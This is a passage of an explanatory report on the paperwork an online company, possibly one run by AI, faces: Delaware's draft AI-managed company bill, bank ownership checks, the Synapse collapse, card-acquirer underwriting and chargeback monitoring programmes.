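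The drafting may have left a large gap in the liability shield, however. The member must add money whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalized, and creditors can enforce that duty. A judgment larger than the AIC's assets would leave it undercapitalized. Read literally, the duty would then require the member to make up the difference, which the shield is supposed to prevent. A court would have to decide which clause prevails.

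The Innovation Attorney raises the narrower problem that the duties to hold capital, keep a log and make disclosures do not determine whether a particular contract binds the company. But the draft calls the AI manager "an agent of the AIC" and lets general legal principles fill gaps, so judges could apply the rules they use for human employees. Those rules often depend on what authority the other side reasonably believed the agent had. Applying them to software would be new but probably not impossible.

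### Congress takes an interest

On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents about the plan. TechSpot reports that Comer wants details of safety assessments and industry involvement, and fears that the AIC could protect owners and investors from liability for harmful actions. He warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do on AI. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

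Outsiders may find the experiment hard to judge even if it goes ahead. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) points out that, under the draft, many records that companies submit to the state would be exempt from Delaware's public-records law. The sandbox committee would have to publish a final report, but only after the last test ends.

As of November 19, no legislator had introduced the bill, but its backers expect one to do so in 2027. It would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it would impose a $1,000 annual tax on each AIC. The law would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

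## Opening a business bank account

Once the example company has its Delaware certificate and tax number, it needs a bank account to receive its customers' money. Neither Delaware nor FinCEN asks who owns the company, so the bank is usually the first institution legally required to find out.

### What the bank must establish

Two federal rules apply, and the older one concerns the company itself. eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks* requires a bank to obtain the company's name, a physical address and a tax number before it opens an account, though proof that the company has applied for the number can be enough. The bank must then verify these details until it has "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of the company. It can use documents, such as certified articles of incorporation, or compare the details with a public database or a credit agency's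 files. It must also check the name against government lists of suspected terrorists.

A bank could do all this without identifying any human. Under the rule, the bank must look into the people with authority over the account only when it cannot verify the company in other ways. Until May 2018, US banks were not federally required to know who owned the companies they served.

The beneficial-ownership rule, which took effect that month, made banks identify anyone who owns 25% or more of a customer company (the *ownership test*) and one person who runs it (the *control test*). Someone who owns half of a holding company that owns 60% of the customer meets the ownership test, because half of 60% is 30%. The bank needs each person's name, address, date of birth and Social Security number, or another identification number if the person is not American. It can open the account first and finish verifying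 these people within a reasonable time.

The rule is much less strict about whether the people named are the real owners. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the person opening the account certifies that the list is accurate "to the best of the individual's knowledge", and the bank may rely on it unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on it. The bank must verify that each named owner is a real person with that name and date of birth, but it need not independently verify that the person owns any of the company. A nominee with genuine papers might therefore pass, as in the UK, although FinCEN expects companies to name their real owners.

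### Why there is always a human name

The ownership test applies to each individual, "if any", with a large enough stake, so it may apply to no one. For example, five founders with 20% each all fall below the threshold. If a company listed on a stock exchange owns the stake, the bank does not have to identify an individual behind it. Nonprofit corporations are exempt from the test.

Every company the rule covers must name a person under the control test, because that test does not include the words "if any". The rule exempts listed companies, banks and some other regulated entities when they open their own accounts, but it covers small online businesses.

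The ownerless company that Bayern described could satisfy the ownership test without naming anyone, but if software made every decision, the company could not truthfully name anyone for the control test. The bank would have to turn the company away or accept the name of someone who did not run it. Delaware's proposed AIC could face the same problem. A bank might accept the human who represents the AIC's member as the controlling individual, but FinCEN would probably have to decide whether that meets the test.

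British and European banks look for a company's beneficial owners first. Under the UK's Money Laundering Regulations 2017, a beneficial owner is someone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, or controls the company in another way. A bank may treat the company's senior manager as the beneficial owner only after it has exhausted all possible means of finding a real one. It must also take reasonable measures to establish the directors' names. The EU's current directive also uses the senior manager as a fallback. A new EU regulation, which applies from July 2027, will lower the threshold slightly, from "more than 25%" to "25% or more". A US bank always asks for someone in control, even when it has found the owners. Under all three systems, the bank ends up with the name of at least one human.

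### One check per bank

Until this year a US bank had to identify a company's owners again whenever the company opened another account, even on the same day. FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026), an order dated February 13, ended that requirement. A bank now has to identify and verify the owners in only three situations:

1. The company opens its first account with that bank.
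2. The bank learns of facts that reasonably call the earlier information into question.
3. The bank's own risk-based procedures call for a new check.

Banks had lobbied for this for years. In 2020 the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, complained that some customers open several accounts at once and that repeating the checks for each one had no corresponding benefit. FinCEN acknowledged that repeated checks might produce useful information, but judged them increasingly inconsistent with rules meant to focus on risk. It also cited President Trump's January 2025 order on cutting the cost of regulation.

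In practice, the new order mostly removes a routine question, because since 2018 FinCEN had let banks reuse the information on file if the customer confirmed that it was still accurate. Even when a bank's procedures call for a new check, the bank can rely on the old information if the customer confirms it, in writing or orally, and the bank records the confirmation. The original rule requires a certification from an individual, but the order refers only to confirmation by "the customer", which is the company, so it is less clear that a human must give it.

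The order is also optional for banks, so a cautious one can keep asking about ownership each time a business opens an account. FinCEN can revoke the relief at any time. More changes are likely, because the Corporate Transparency Act requires FinCEN to revise the bank rule. Morrison Foerster notes that the agency can do that now that it has finished cutting back ownership reports to the government.

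The example company can therefore add a savings account at its bank without naming its owner again, but it would face the full check at a second bank. Banks used to have an easy chance to ask about ownership whenever a company opened a new account. Losing that chance hardly matters for most small firms, but it makes a bank less likely to notice that a company has a new owner, and the bank might not find out until something looks odd.

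### The app, the middleware firm and the bank

Many online founders use an app from a company that is not a bank instead of applying to a bank directly. This arrangement is called *banking-as-a-service*. The best-documented example is Synapse, a California firm that went bankrupt in 2024.

| Layer | What it does | Who filled it at Synapse |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Deposits money and sees a balance in the app | Mostly individual savers, and some businesses |
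| App | Finds customers and gives them a way to bank on a screen | About 100 financial technology companies (fintechs), such as the savings app Yotta |
| Middleware firm | Passes instructions between the apps and the banks, and tracks each customer's balance | Synapse |
| Partner bank | Holds the money, issues cards and makes transfers | Evolve, Lineage, AMG and American Bank |

The app usually collects the founder's details and documents, but the partner bank remains legally responsible for checking them. A bank may treat another institution's check as its own only if a federal financial regulator supervises that institution and the institution certifies each year that it runs an anti-money-laundering program. An ordinary app or middleware firm does not qualify, but it can do the checks as the bank's contractor, in which case the bank is responsible for its mistakes.

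Partner banks often keep many customers' money in one *pooled account*. *Chapter 11 Trustee's Second Status Report* (McWilliams, 2024) describes this as an account that a company manages for its users' benefit without owning the money. The bank can see the total but may depend on the middleware firm's ledger to know how much belongs to each customer.

Suppose a partner bank holds $1,000 in a pooled account for a bakery, a designer and the example company, and the middleware firm's ledger also shows $1,000. The example company spends $150 with its debit card. The bank pays, leaving $850 in the account, but a software fault stops the middleware firm from recording the payment.

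| Customer | Middleware firm's ledger | Correct balance | Payout if everyone takes an equal percentage cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example company | $500 | $350 | $425 |
| Bakery | $300 | $300 | $255 |
| Designer | $200 | $200 | $170 |
| Total | $1,000 | $850 | $850 |

The bank's total shows that $150 is missing but not whose balance is wrong. If the bank cuts every balance by 15%, the example company receives $75 too much and the other two receive too little. If the bank instead pays the full balances in the ledger, and the example company and the bakery withdraw first, only $50 remains for the designer.

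Deposit insurance would not help, because the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) pays depositors when a bank fails. This bank is healthy and still has every dollar that its own books show.

### How Synapse's ledgers came apart

At Synapse, the records had to match across several banks. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's lawsuit, *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (2025), Synapse worked with only one bank, Evolve, in 2017. In 2023 it began moving many customers' deposits to other banks through a brokerage it owned. Evolve still handled those customers' debit cards and incoming transfers, Lineage sent their outgoing transfers, and AMG and other banks held their deposits. A customer's money could therefore pass through three banks in a week, and Synapse was responsible for recording where it was.

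The CFPB alleges that by September 2023 Evolve and Synapse both knew that Evolve held tens of millions of dollars less than it should have. Each has publicly blamed the other. *CFPB Allocates $46 Million To Synapse/Evolve Victims In First-Ever Fintech Bailout* (Mikula, 2025) reports that staff at both firms were emailing about much larger discrepancies in November 2022. Evolve's auditors still approved its accounts without reservation for every year from 2021 to 2024.

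Synapse filed for bankruptcy on April 22, 2024, and tried to sell its business for $9.7 million. The buyer insisted that Evolve's customer accounts be fully funded first, and the sale collapsed when Synapse and Evolve could not agree on how to do that. On May 11, Evolve lost access to the online dashboard that showed customers' balances, and Synapse stopped sending its daily ledger reports. Evolve froze all activity the same day, and Lineage also stopped processing transactions. Customers could not use their cards, pay rent or receive their wages.

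Jelena McWilliams, a former FDIC chair, took over Synapse as bankruptcy trustee on May 24. She found that the partner banks had no established way to share data. One of them, Lineage, reported that it did not have enough information about customers who had not come to it directly, so it could not tell whether any of their money was missing. Only two former Synapse engineers knew the master passwords to the cloud system that held some of the ledger records, and neither had replied to her.

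### Who lost access, and what came back

Nobody seems to have published an exact count of the people affected. The CFPB's complaint refers only to "thousands of consumers". A news story from June 2024, republished by EMEA Tribune, puts the number at more than 100,000. The higher figure fits better with McWilliams's report, which lists about 45,500 accounts with less than a dollar in them at three of the banks, though some people may have had more than one account.

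The size of the shortfall is also uncertain:

| Estimate | Source and basis |
|---|---|
| $85 million | McWilliams's first report, June 2024 |
| $65–96 million | Her second report, a week later |
| $60–90 million | The CFPB, citing her work |
| About $92 million | Finra, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, for one bank that appears to be Evolve |
| About $46 million | $265 million owed minus $219 million held, from early court filings |

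McWilliams's second report gave a range because it was unclear whether about $31 million in interest and rebates held by some banks belonged to customers. She doubted that anyone could match the records to the last dollar, and the bankruptcy estate had no money for a full investigation.

The banks began paying customers in May and June 2024 and have since handed out most of the roughly $219 million they held, according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal*. If customers were owed $265 million, they have received at most 83 cents on the dollar overall, but the money was spread very unevenly. AMG reported no shortfall in the funds it held. Evolve offered one customer $0.84 on a balance of $10,328 and another $9.01 on $28,660, according to screenshots seen by Banking Dive. The four banks have paid what they believe they owed, according to American Banker's *CFPB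 to refund $46 million to Synapse victims*, so further recovery depends largely on public money.

That money comes from a fund of penalties that the CFPB has collected in other cases. The bureau could use the fund to pay Synapse's customers only after winning a penalty against Synapse, and a court imposed one of $1 in September 2025. CFPB's *Civil Penalty Fund* records an allocation of $46,248,291 that November. This would cover the whole gap on the lowest estimate and about half of it on Finra's. Mikula notes that the allocation nearly equals the difference in the early court filings, but says this may be a coincidence.

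Payment has been slow. In May 2026, two years after the freeze, the CFPB had not begun taking claims, according to *Notice to California Yotta Technologies Inc. Customers* (2026) from DFPI, California's financial regulator. DFPI fined Yotta $1 million for misleading customers about the risk to their accounts. One customer told Banking Dive that he had trusted the FDIC logo on Yotta's website and still could not access about $10,000.

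### What changed for companies opening accounts

Stricter identity checks would probably not have prevented the Synapse collapse. The official accounts describe a failure to track money, not to identify customers. They also show that a partner bank can depend on another firm's records to know whose money it holds. Checking a founder's identity is less useful if the bank cannot reliably connect the founder to a balance.

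Regulators have acted against two of the partner banks, but neither case shows that Synapse's bankruptcy changed how accounts are opened. In June 2024, a month after the freeze, the Federal Reserve ordered Evolve to improve its risk management and anti-money-laundering controls, and barred it from new fintech partnerships without regulators' approval. But the order was based on examinations from 2023, and the Federal Reserve described it as independent of the bankruptcy. Lineage agreed to an FDIC order dated June 24, 2026. *Former Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Agrees to FDIC Consent Order* (PYMNTS, 2026) lists the order's demands, which cover earnings, problem loans, capital and reliance on deposits from brokers, but not how Lineage identifies its customers.

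The most direct response to Synapse was the FDIC's *Recordkeeping for Custodial Accounts* (2024), a proposed rule for pooled accounts from which customers can make payments. A bank would have to keep records of whose money was in the account, or have direct access to those records, and reconcile the balances every day. In the invented example, the bank would have noticed the missing $150 that evening, while the card payment was still easy to trace. The proposal uses "beneficial owners" to mean the people entitled to the money, not the people who own a company.

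Small banks had reason to worry about the cost because the proposal set no minimum bank size, as Davis Polk (2024) noted. The FDIC withdrew several other proposals in March 2025 but did not withdraw this one or say what it would do with it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Administration Outlook* (2025). It appears to still be a proposal. On November 17, 2026, the FDIC proposed another rule on custodial deposits, which does not replace the record-keeping proposal. PYMNTS's *FDIC Proposal Details How Banks Can Pay FinTechs in Deposit Deals* (2026) describes the new rule as dealing with banks that pay fintechs to run deposit programs for trusts and retirement plans.

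At least one fintech clearly became stricter with foreign-owned companies. In the summer of 2024 Mercury, an app popular with startups, told business customers in Ukraine and several other countries that it would close their accounts. The likelier cause seems to be pressure from the FDIC, which had been pressing one of Mercury's partner banks about how it checked foreign customers. The timing also suggests a link with Synapse, whose services Mercury had once used, but Mercury had already left Synapse and was in a legal dispute with it by December 2023.

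The idea that banks have become stricter with small US companies is mostly supposition. Banks may plausibly want more documents from fintech apps' customers now, since Evolve's troubles gave them good reason to be careful. But fintechs do not generally publish how many applications they reject or why, so there is no good way to compare the years before and after the collapse.

Federal policy has meanwhile moved toward lighter requirements. American Banker's *FDIC proposes GENIUS regime, AML rollback and final debanking rule* reports that the agency has proposed reducing banks' anti-money-laundering duties. The FDIC also lists law-abiding customers' ability to get and keep bank accounts among its priorities. If small companies face harder questions from apps in 2026, the cause is more likely to be the partner banks' fear of losses than a new federal rule.

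## Being accepted to take card payments

The example company can now hold money, but its customers pay by card, so it also needs an acquirer, the bank that connects merchants to the card networks. Small online firms usually reach one through a payment processor such as Stripe, which signs up merchants under its own arrangements with banks. The acquirer or processor checks the identity of the company and the people behind it, much as a bank does. It also does *underwriting*, judging how much money it could lose on the merchant and whether the merchant could pay it back.

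The acquirer can lose money because a customer can have a card payment reversed months after the merchant has received and spent it. The acquirer must then repay the customer's bank, even if the merchant has gone bankrupt. *Merchant Processing* (2014), a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, calls card processing "technically not an extension of credit" but warns that the acquirer relies on the merchant's creditworthiness. In practice this is close to lending, so a founder with a genuine passport and a clean record can still be refused because of what she sells or how long her customers wait for it.

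### What the acquirer could lose

Suppose the company sells 1,000 copies of its $20 tool each month through its own website, for $20,000. Customers want their money back on 2% of orders. According to the OCC, the acquirer can be liable for a payment for as long as 180 days, so about six months of sales are open to dispute at any given time. To protect itself, the processor keeps 10% of each sale as a *reserve* and releases it after six months, so the reserve builds up to $12,000.

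Then the company goes bust and stops paying refunds. The table compares what happens if it delivered the software immediately or if each customer had to wait three months, for example for a new version.

| | Immediate delivery | Delivery after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Orders paid for but not delivered | $0 | $60,000 |
| Refunds due on six months of delivered orders, at most | $2,400 | $2,400 |
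| Total the acquirer may have to repay | $2,400 | $62,400 |
| Reserve | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Result for the acquirer | Fully covered | $50,400 loss |

The owner and the monthly sales are the same in both columns. To cover the second case in full, the processor would have to hold back 52% of every sale, which would leave the company little money to operate. If the acquirer earns 1% of sales after its costs, or $200 a month, it would need 21 years to earn back the loss. A new business is riskier still, because after three months the reserve would hold only $6,000 against $60,000 of undelivered orders.

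The handbook gives airline tickets and health club memberships as examples of this danger. It also warns that losses from reversed payments can wipe out a bank's capital within days.

### Signing up with a processor

Some questions on an application make sense only as underwriting. Checkout.com's *Required verification information for US businesses* includes the company's annual card volume, average price and largest transaction. A processor needs these figures for a calculation like the one above, but they don't help to identify anyone.

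Stripe's service terms accept businesses, including sole proprietors, nonprofits and public bodies. They also let Stripe obtain the credit history of the company or its representative, who is the main human involved. Under Stripe's general terms, only "people 13 years of age or older" may open an account, and a minor must add an adult who accepts liability for the minor's actions. Read literally, this rule also prevents software from opening an account, though Stripe presumably wrote it with teenagers in mind. A version of the agreement for users in Luxembourg also requires the representative to be a director, an executive or someone else with significant responsibility for running the business.

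In the United States, the representative gives the last four digits of a Social Security number or individual taxpayer number at sign-up. Stripe asks all the listed owners for theirs only when the account has processed $500,000 over its lifetime. The example company would take 25 months to reach that total. The later request would change nothing for this company, since its owner is probably also its representative, but it could matter for a company whose owners leave the paperwork to a manager.

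Stripe checks owners more thoroughly in some other countries. Its *Company beneficial ownership and director requirement* explains that Stripe compares the names it receives with the national company register. It can't do this for a Delaware company, because Delaware does not record owners. Stripe's *Upcoming requirements updates* describes changes it made in 2026 to its checks on owners and directors in Europe to align with British and Irish regulation.

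The website and the bank account matter more for underwriting than for identity. The OCC expects an acquirer to make sure an online merchant's site gives the operator's real name, contact details, delivery times and refund policy, since customers who can reach the seller are less likely to dispute a charge with their bank. The processor sends the company's earnings to the bank account, but Stripe can also take money out of it if the company's Stripe balance falls below zero.

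### Who reads the application, and who guarantees it

Stripe does not appear to publish how many applications its staff read, but software is taking over some of the work that needs judgment. Stripe's *Everything we announced at Sessions 2026* (2026) previews tools that estimate the fraud risk of new merchants, predict which ones will fail to pay what they owe, and use language models to review their websites for suspicious activity.

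The OCC accepts lighter underwriting for small, low-risk merchants, but says a senior officer should approve those with high sales volumes. With sales of $20,000 a month, the example company would probably be accepted or rejected without anyone reading its application. A human has to apply, but nothing in these documents requires a human to decide whether to accept the company.

The company, not its owner, normally owes the processor for refunds and reversed payments. A sole proprietor has no separate company, so Stripe's terms bind that person directly. Stripe can also demand a guarantee from any user at any time, though it must state the amount and its reasons. It can suspend the account of a user who doesn't provide one. Traditional acquirers often ask the owners of small companies for a personal guarantee at the start. An owner who signs one gives up much of the company's protection against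 personal liability.

The guarantor doesn't always have to be a human. Stripe's terms allow a parent company or a bank to give the guarantee, or the business can supply a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay. An AIC, the AI-managed company in Delaware's draft bill, could in principle satisfy a demand for a guarantee if its parent company had enough money.

### After acceptance

Approval to take card payments is less of a one-time check than approval at a bank. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) requires acquirers to monitor merchants' sales, refunds and websites for as long as the merchants process payments. An acquirer must repeat the whole sign-up screening if it learns or suspects that a merchant has changed owners, or if the merchant moves to another country or changes its line of business. Stripe's users must also promptly report any change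 of representative or owner.

Checkout.com's *What changes is Mastercard making to its scam monitoring program?* explains that since July 24, 2026, Mastercard has also required the processor to investigate a merchant within 72 hours if it triggers any of several warning signs of a possible scam. For merchants with less than six months of history and more than 500 Mastercard transactions a month, one sign is that refunds and reversed payments together exceed 5% of purchases over 30 days. If 600 of the example company's monthly sales were on Mastercard, 31 unhappy customers would be enough, even if the company refunded them all promptly.

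The processor reviews the merchant's website and recent transactions and may ask the merchant to explain them. If it concludes that there is a scam, it must immediately stop the merchant from taking Mastercard payments. An AI agent could answer the processor's questions at any hour, which many owners could not do. But the agent would need access to accurate records, and the processor might still want to hear from the representative.

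A merchant in trouble can also lose access to money it has already earned. When Stripe thinks the risk has increased, it can create a reserve or change the terms of an existing one, and it can fill the reserve from new sales or the company's bank account. Stripe pays no interest on the reserve and returns it only once satisfied that the risk has passed. For a firm with few savings, this can be as damaging as losing the account. A reserve works equally well against a company run by software, because the processor already holds the money and does not have to find anyone.

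### The list of terminated merchants

A terminated merchant could apply to another processor, so the card industry keeps a shared list of terminated merchants. Mastercard runs the list, which was called MATCH (Mastercard Alert to Control High-risk Merchants) and is now MATCH Pro. An acquirer must search it before accepting a merchant. If either the acquirer or the merchant ends the relationship, and the acquirer has reason to believe that one of 11 listed problems exists, the acquirer must add the merchant within five days. The problems include fraud, excessive reversed payments, illegal sales, insolvency and failure to meet the card industry's data security standard.

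Each entry can name up to five "principal owners", whom Mastercard defines as anyone who owns or controls the merchant or has rights to its account. Unlike the bank rule, this definition has no 25% threshold, and read literally it could cover a manager who owns nothing.

This is why forming a new company does not give its owner a fresh start. Suppose the example company loses its account for fraud, and its owner forms another LLC the next day with a new name and tax number. When the new company applies to an acquirer, the search also covers the owner's name, home address, phone number, email address, Social Security number and driver's license. An exact match on any of these raises an alert. The search also catches names that sound alike or differ by a likely typing error, so "Lee" can match "Leigh". If another acquirer lists the merchant within a year after the search, the acquirer that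 ran the search can find out. Stripe's terms also forbid anyone to open an account for the benefit of a user Stripe has terminated.

The system automatically deletes an entry after five years. In theory an entry is only a warning, and an acquirer may still accept the merchant, but many refuse anyone on the list, whatever the reason for the entry, according to *Mastercard Alert to Control High Risk Merchants (MATCH) Pro*, an article in the payments trade magazine The Green Sheet. Acquirers that do accept listed merchants charge them much more.

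That is a heavy penalty for a decision that a private firm makes without a hearing. OCC noted in 2014 that it was not uncommon for merchants to end up on the list for technical violations of their agreements. The grounds for removal are narrow:

- The acquirer tells Mastercard that it added the merchant by mistake.
- The merchant was listed for failing to meet the data security standard and now meets it.

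A merchant that wants to challenge its entry must normally persuade the firm that listed it. People can also send Mastercard a request under privacy law, but according to its privacy notice (Mastercard, 2025), it redirects such requests to that firm where appropriate. Acquirers must now answer a removal request within 30 days and give the reason for the entry. Previously, according to The Green Sheet, they had no duty to respond. Mastercard also forbids acquirers to threaten a listing just to collect a debt over a minor matter.

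Some challenges succeed. The Green Sheet describes a merchant that was listed because of the business name shown on customers' card statements. The merchant cleared itself with evidence that its payment firms had promoted and approved the exact settings in question.

The list works best when the person named really ran the business. One of the 11 reasons for listing is identity theft, where somebody opened the merchant account in another person's name. Mastercard tells acquirers to take extra care with these entries because the real person may not know about the fraud. A nominee who willingly lent a name would have less excuse, and could be shut out of card payments for five years because of a business somebody else ran. Software has no Social Security number to list, so the entry would name whichever human had stood in for it.

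### Letting another firm be the seller

The company can avoid part of this by selling through a *merchant of record*, a firm that is legally the seller to the customer. That firm takes the card payment, so the acquirer treats it as the merchant. Stripe opened its merchant-of-record service, Managed Payments, to all digital businesses in 2026. The service handles sales taxes in more than 80 countries, fraud prevention, disputes and customer support. The example company could use it for the $20 tool but not for its physical goods.

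| Task | Selling directly | Selling through a merchant of record |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfy an acquirer | The company | The merchant of record |
| Charge and pay sales taxes | The company | The merchant of record |
| Answer disputed payments | The company | The merchant of record |
| Prove who owns and runs the company | The company, to its processor | The company, to the merchant of record |
| Pay tax on the profits | The company | The company |

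The fourth row barely changes. Stripe's general terms apply to every user, so a seller on Managed Payments still needs an account that a person has opened. Paddle, another merchant of record, verifies businesses and their owners and reviews their websites before it lets them sell. These firms have reason to be careful, because each seller's angry customers count against the firm's own standing with the card networks. A founder who chooses this route deals with fewer institutions and signs fewer forms, but still has to give at least one institution the name of a person.

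### Paying and being paid

Stripe also launched several products for AI agents in 2026, but most of them only let an agent spend money, not open a merchant account. With the agent version of Link, Stripe's consumer wallet, a person allows an agent to buy things for them. Stripe issues a one-time card for each task, so the agent never sees the real card details, and the person approves each payment (Stripe, 2026).

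Other products leave the agent more freedom. Stripe has previewed single-use cards that a business can issue to its agents to make purchases autonomously. It has also announced business accounts in which agents can pay invoices and send money, with a human confirming key actions.

Stripe Projects comes closest to letting an agent set up a business. It lets an agent sign up for hosting, databases and other services on a developer's behalf, and the developer can cap what the agent spends with each provider. Banna writes in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* that an agent can use it to launch a product and bill users "without a human clicking through a dashboard". But the revenue goes to a Stripe account that a person opened, and that person's company owes any refunds.

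The difference comes from the underwriting problem. A buyer needs money and permission only at the moment of purchase, and a spending cap limits the possible loss, but a merchant must still be able to repay its customers months later. Stripe's terms also let the company rely on any instruction given inside an account, so the account holder is normally bound if an agent makes a foolish purchase or promises a refund.

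Cryptocurrency is the main exception. Stripe now lets developers create wallets for agents to hold stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. Nobody has to underwrite a wallet before it can receive stablecoins, because the sender's bank cannot reverse the payment. For the same reason, a customer who never received the $20 tool could get the money back only if the seller chose to refund it.

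## Chargebacks, appeals and lawsuits

The example company will eventually have to answer a complaint. A customer may ask their bank to reverse a payment, a platform may suspend the company's account, or somebody may sue. Software can write the reply to a bank, and often already does. An appeal to a platform sometimes needs the person named on the account. A company nearly always needs a human to defend it in court, though not necessarily its owner.

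### How a chargeback works

Suppose a customer who bought the $20 tool tells her bank that it never worked. Stripe's *How disputes work* describes what happens next:

1. The customer files a claim with the bank that issued her card, usually within 120 days of paying.
2. The bank takes the $20 back through the card network. Stripe deducts it from the company's balance, along with a fee that most merchants don't get back even if they win.
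3. The company sees the claim and either accepts it or sends evidence against it, usually within 7 to 21 days.
4. The customer's bank reads the evidence and decides, usually within 60 to 75 days.
5. In some cases the dispute continues to *pre-arbitration*, a further exchange between the customer's bank and the merchant's processor, and then to *arbitration*, in which the card network decides.

The deadline for a reply can be tight. According to Adyen's *Visa chargebacks*, a guide from another payment processor, since July 2025 merchants have had 9 days to contest chargebacks on Visa payments processed locally in the United States or Canada, and 18 days elsewhere.

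The company gets one chance to respond, and must do so in writing. According to Stripe's *Respond to disputes*, banks will not watch a video, follow a link or act on a request to call. For the $20 tool, the evidence might be a download record, the customer's emails and the refund policy. Whoever submits the response ticks a box confirming that it is final. They do not have to swear to anything or show identification, so the company can answer a chargeback without a human.

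Few sellers of cheap products would take a dispute all the way to arbitration. PayPal's *Chargebacks, Retrievals, and Pre-Arbs* lists the loser's fee as $500 for Visa and $575 for Mastercard. A merchant that risks $500 to recover $20 needs a more than 96% chance of winning to break even. Replying to the initial dispute is less risky. Stripe charges a fee for contesting a dispute and returns it if the merchant wins, so with a $15 fee, the merchant would break even on the same $20 at a 43% chance of winning.

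### Software on both sides

Software can already handle most of this work for the merchant. Stripe offers a template that automatically accepts any dispute under $15, a limit the merchant can change. Stripe's *Smart Disputes* describes a tool, still in public preview, that uses AI to assemble evidence for eligible disputes. If the merchant does nothing, the tool submits the evidence just before the deadline. Stripe still holds the merchant responsible for the accuracy of that evidence.

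Doing nothing has the opposite effect at Braintree, PayPal's card-processing service, which accepts an unanswered chargeback on the merchant's behalf to limit the fees that card networks charge for not responding. Chargebacks911's *Visa Rule Changes* reports that since April 2025 Visa has charged US merchants $7 when a dispute expires without a response, up from $1. A company that ignored the $20 claim could lose $42 if its processor charged $15 per chargeback, as Braintree does, and passed on Visa's fee.

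The customer's bank is automating its side of disputes too. Visa (2026) counted 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019, and announced tools for both merchants and banks. One writes merchants' responses with generative AI and predicts their chances of winning. Another summarizes merchants' documents for the bank's analysts. In a $20 dispute, the analyst may be the only person other than the customer who reads anything about the case.

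### How many disputes are too many

Card networks also count disputes, and a merchant with too many can lose the ability to take cards even if it answers every one. In June 2025 Visa merged its programs for fraud and disputes into the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP). Each month, Visa adds up a merchant's fraud reports and disputes and divides the total by its number of settled payments (Visa, 2025). Only payments made without the card present count, which includes all online sales. In the United States, Canada, the EU and Asia-Pacific, Visa classes a merchant as "excessive" if this ratio is at least 1.5% and the merchant has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in the month. Until April 2026 the ratio threshold was 2.2%.

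Stripe's *Dispute and fraud card monitoring programs* also lists a much lower Visa threshold, of five fraud reports and disputes and a ratio of 0.5%, above which Visa "may" charge fees. Visa's fact sheet doesn't list this threshold for merchants. The threshold probably matters mainly when the merchant's acquirer has too many disputes overall. According to Checkout.com's *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program VAMP*, Visa's fees then apply to merchants with ratios of 0.5% or more.

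Mastercard calculates a merchant's chargeback ratio by dividing this month's chargebacks by last month's payments. According to Stripe, a merchant is "excessive" at 100 chargebacks and a ratio of 1.5%, and "high excessive" at 300 chargebacks and 3%.

Suppose again that 600 of the example company's 1,000 monthly sales are on Mastercard and 400 are on Visa. Each program applies only if the company reaches both the count and the percentage.

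| Program | Threshold | Monthly total that would put the company over | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, lower threshold | 5 and 0.5% | 5 fraud reports and disputes | Possible fees of $4 or $8 for each one |
| Visa, excessive | 1,500 and 1.5% | 1,500, practically out of reach | $8 for each one |
| Mastercard, excessive | 100 and 1.5% | 100 chargebacks, or one for every six sales | Fines from the second month |
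| Mastercard, high excessive | 300 and 3% | 300 chargebacks, or one for every two sales | Higher fines from the third month |

On percentages alone, nine Mastercard chargebacks would put the company over the limit, but the minimum counts protect small sellers. Visa's lower threshold is the easiest to cross. A fraudulent payment can count twice, once as a fraud report and once as a dispute, so three customers using stolen cards could be enough to cross it.

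Crossing Visa's lower threshold would cost a merchant only $20 to $40 for five disputes. A merchant with no breach in the previous 12 months also gets 90 days to fix the problem, according to Antom's *Card scheme's monitoring program*. PayPal's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that a merchant can leave the program after one month back under the limits.

Mastercard's program is much harsher. A merchant that stays in the "excessive" category pays nothing in the first month, $1,000 in each of the next two and $5,000 a month from the fourth. From the seventh month it pays $25,000 a month, more than twice the example company's $12,000 in monthly Mastercard sales. The chargebacks would cost another $3,500 a month if the processor charged $15 for each. To leave the program, a merchant must stay below the thresholds for three consecutive months.

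The processor would probably drop the company long before then. Under Mastercard's separate rule on suspected scams, far fewer complaints could trigger an investigation of a new seller. If an acquirer even suspects that a merchant has breached the excessive-chargeback program, it must repeat the whole sign-up screening, including the checks on the principal owners. A company whose software answers every chargeback could therefore still have its owners checked again.

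The networks are also tightening their rules for new and small merchants. In October 2026 Visa introduced a program in Asia-Pacific to identify risky merchants soon after they start trading, using thresholds that Visa doesn't publish. Once Visa identifies a merchant, the processor must either refute the finding within ten days or terminate the merchant, according to Checkout.com's *Scheme monitoring programs*. The merchant doesn't argue its own case, so it has to get its evidence to the processor quickly.

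Mastercard's next program starts in April 2027, according to *Mastercard Global Merchant Audit Program Explained*, a guide from ChargebackHelp, which sells dispute software. One new category covers businesses with at least $5,000 in reported fraud and other chargebacks in a month, if these make up at least 5% of the previous month's sales by number. The example company would reach $5,000 after 250 such sales, but a firm that sold 200 courses at $500 each would reach it after ten. Mastercard also plans to lower its 1.5% threshold in steps to 0.9% by 2031.

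### Appealing a suspension

When a marketplace or app store suspends an account, the business normally appeals through an online form. Amazon, for example, usually asks a suspended seller for a *plan of action* that explains what caused the problem, what the seller has done about it and how they will prevent it from happening again. If buyers have questioned whether goods are genuine, Amazon also wants invoices from the seller's suppliers. An AI agent with access to the company's records could write a good plan of action, but it could not honestly supply invoices if the company has none.

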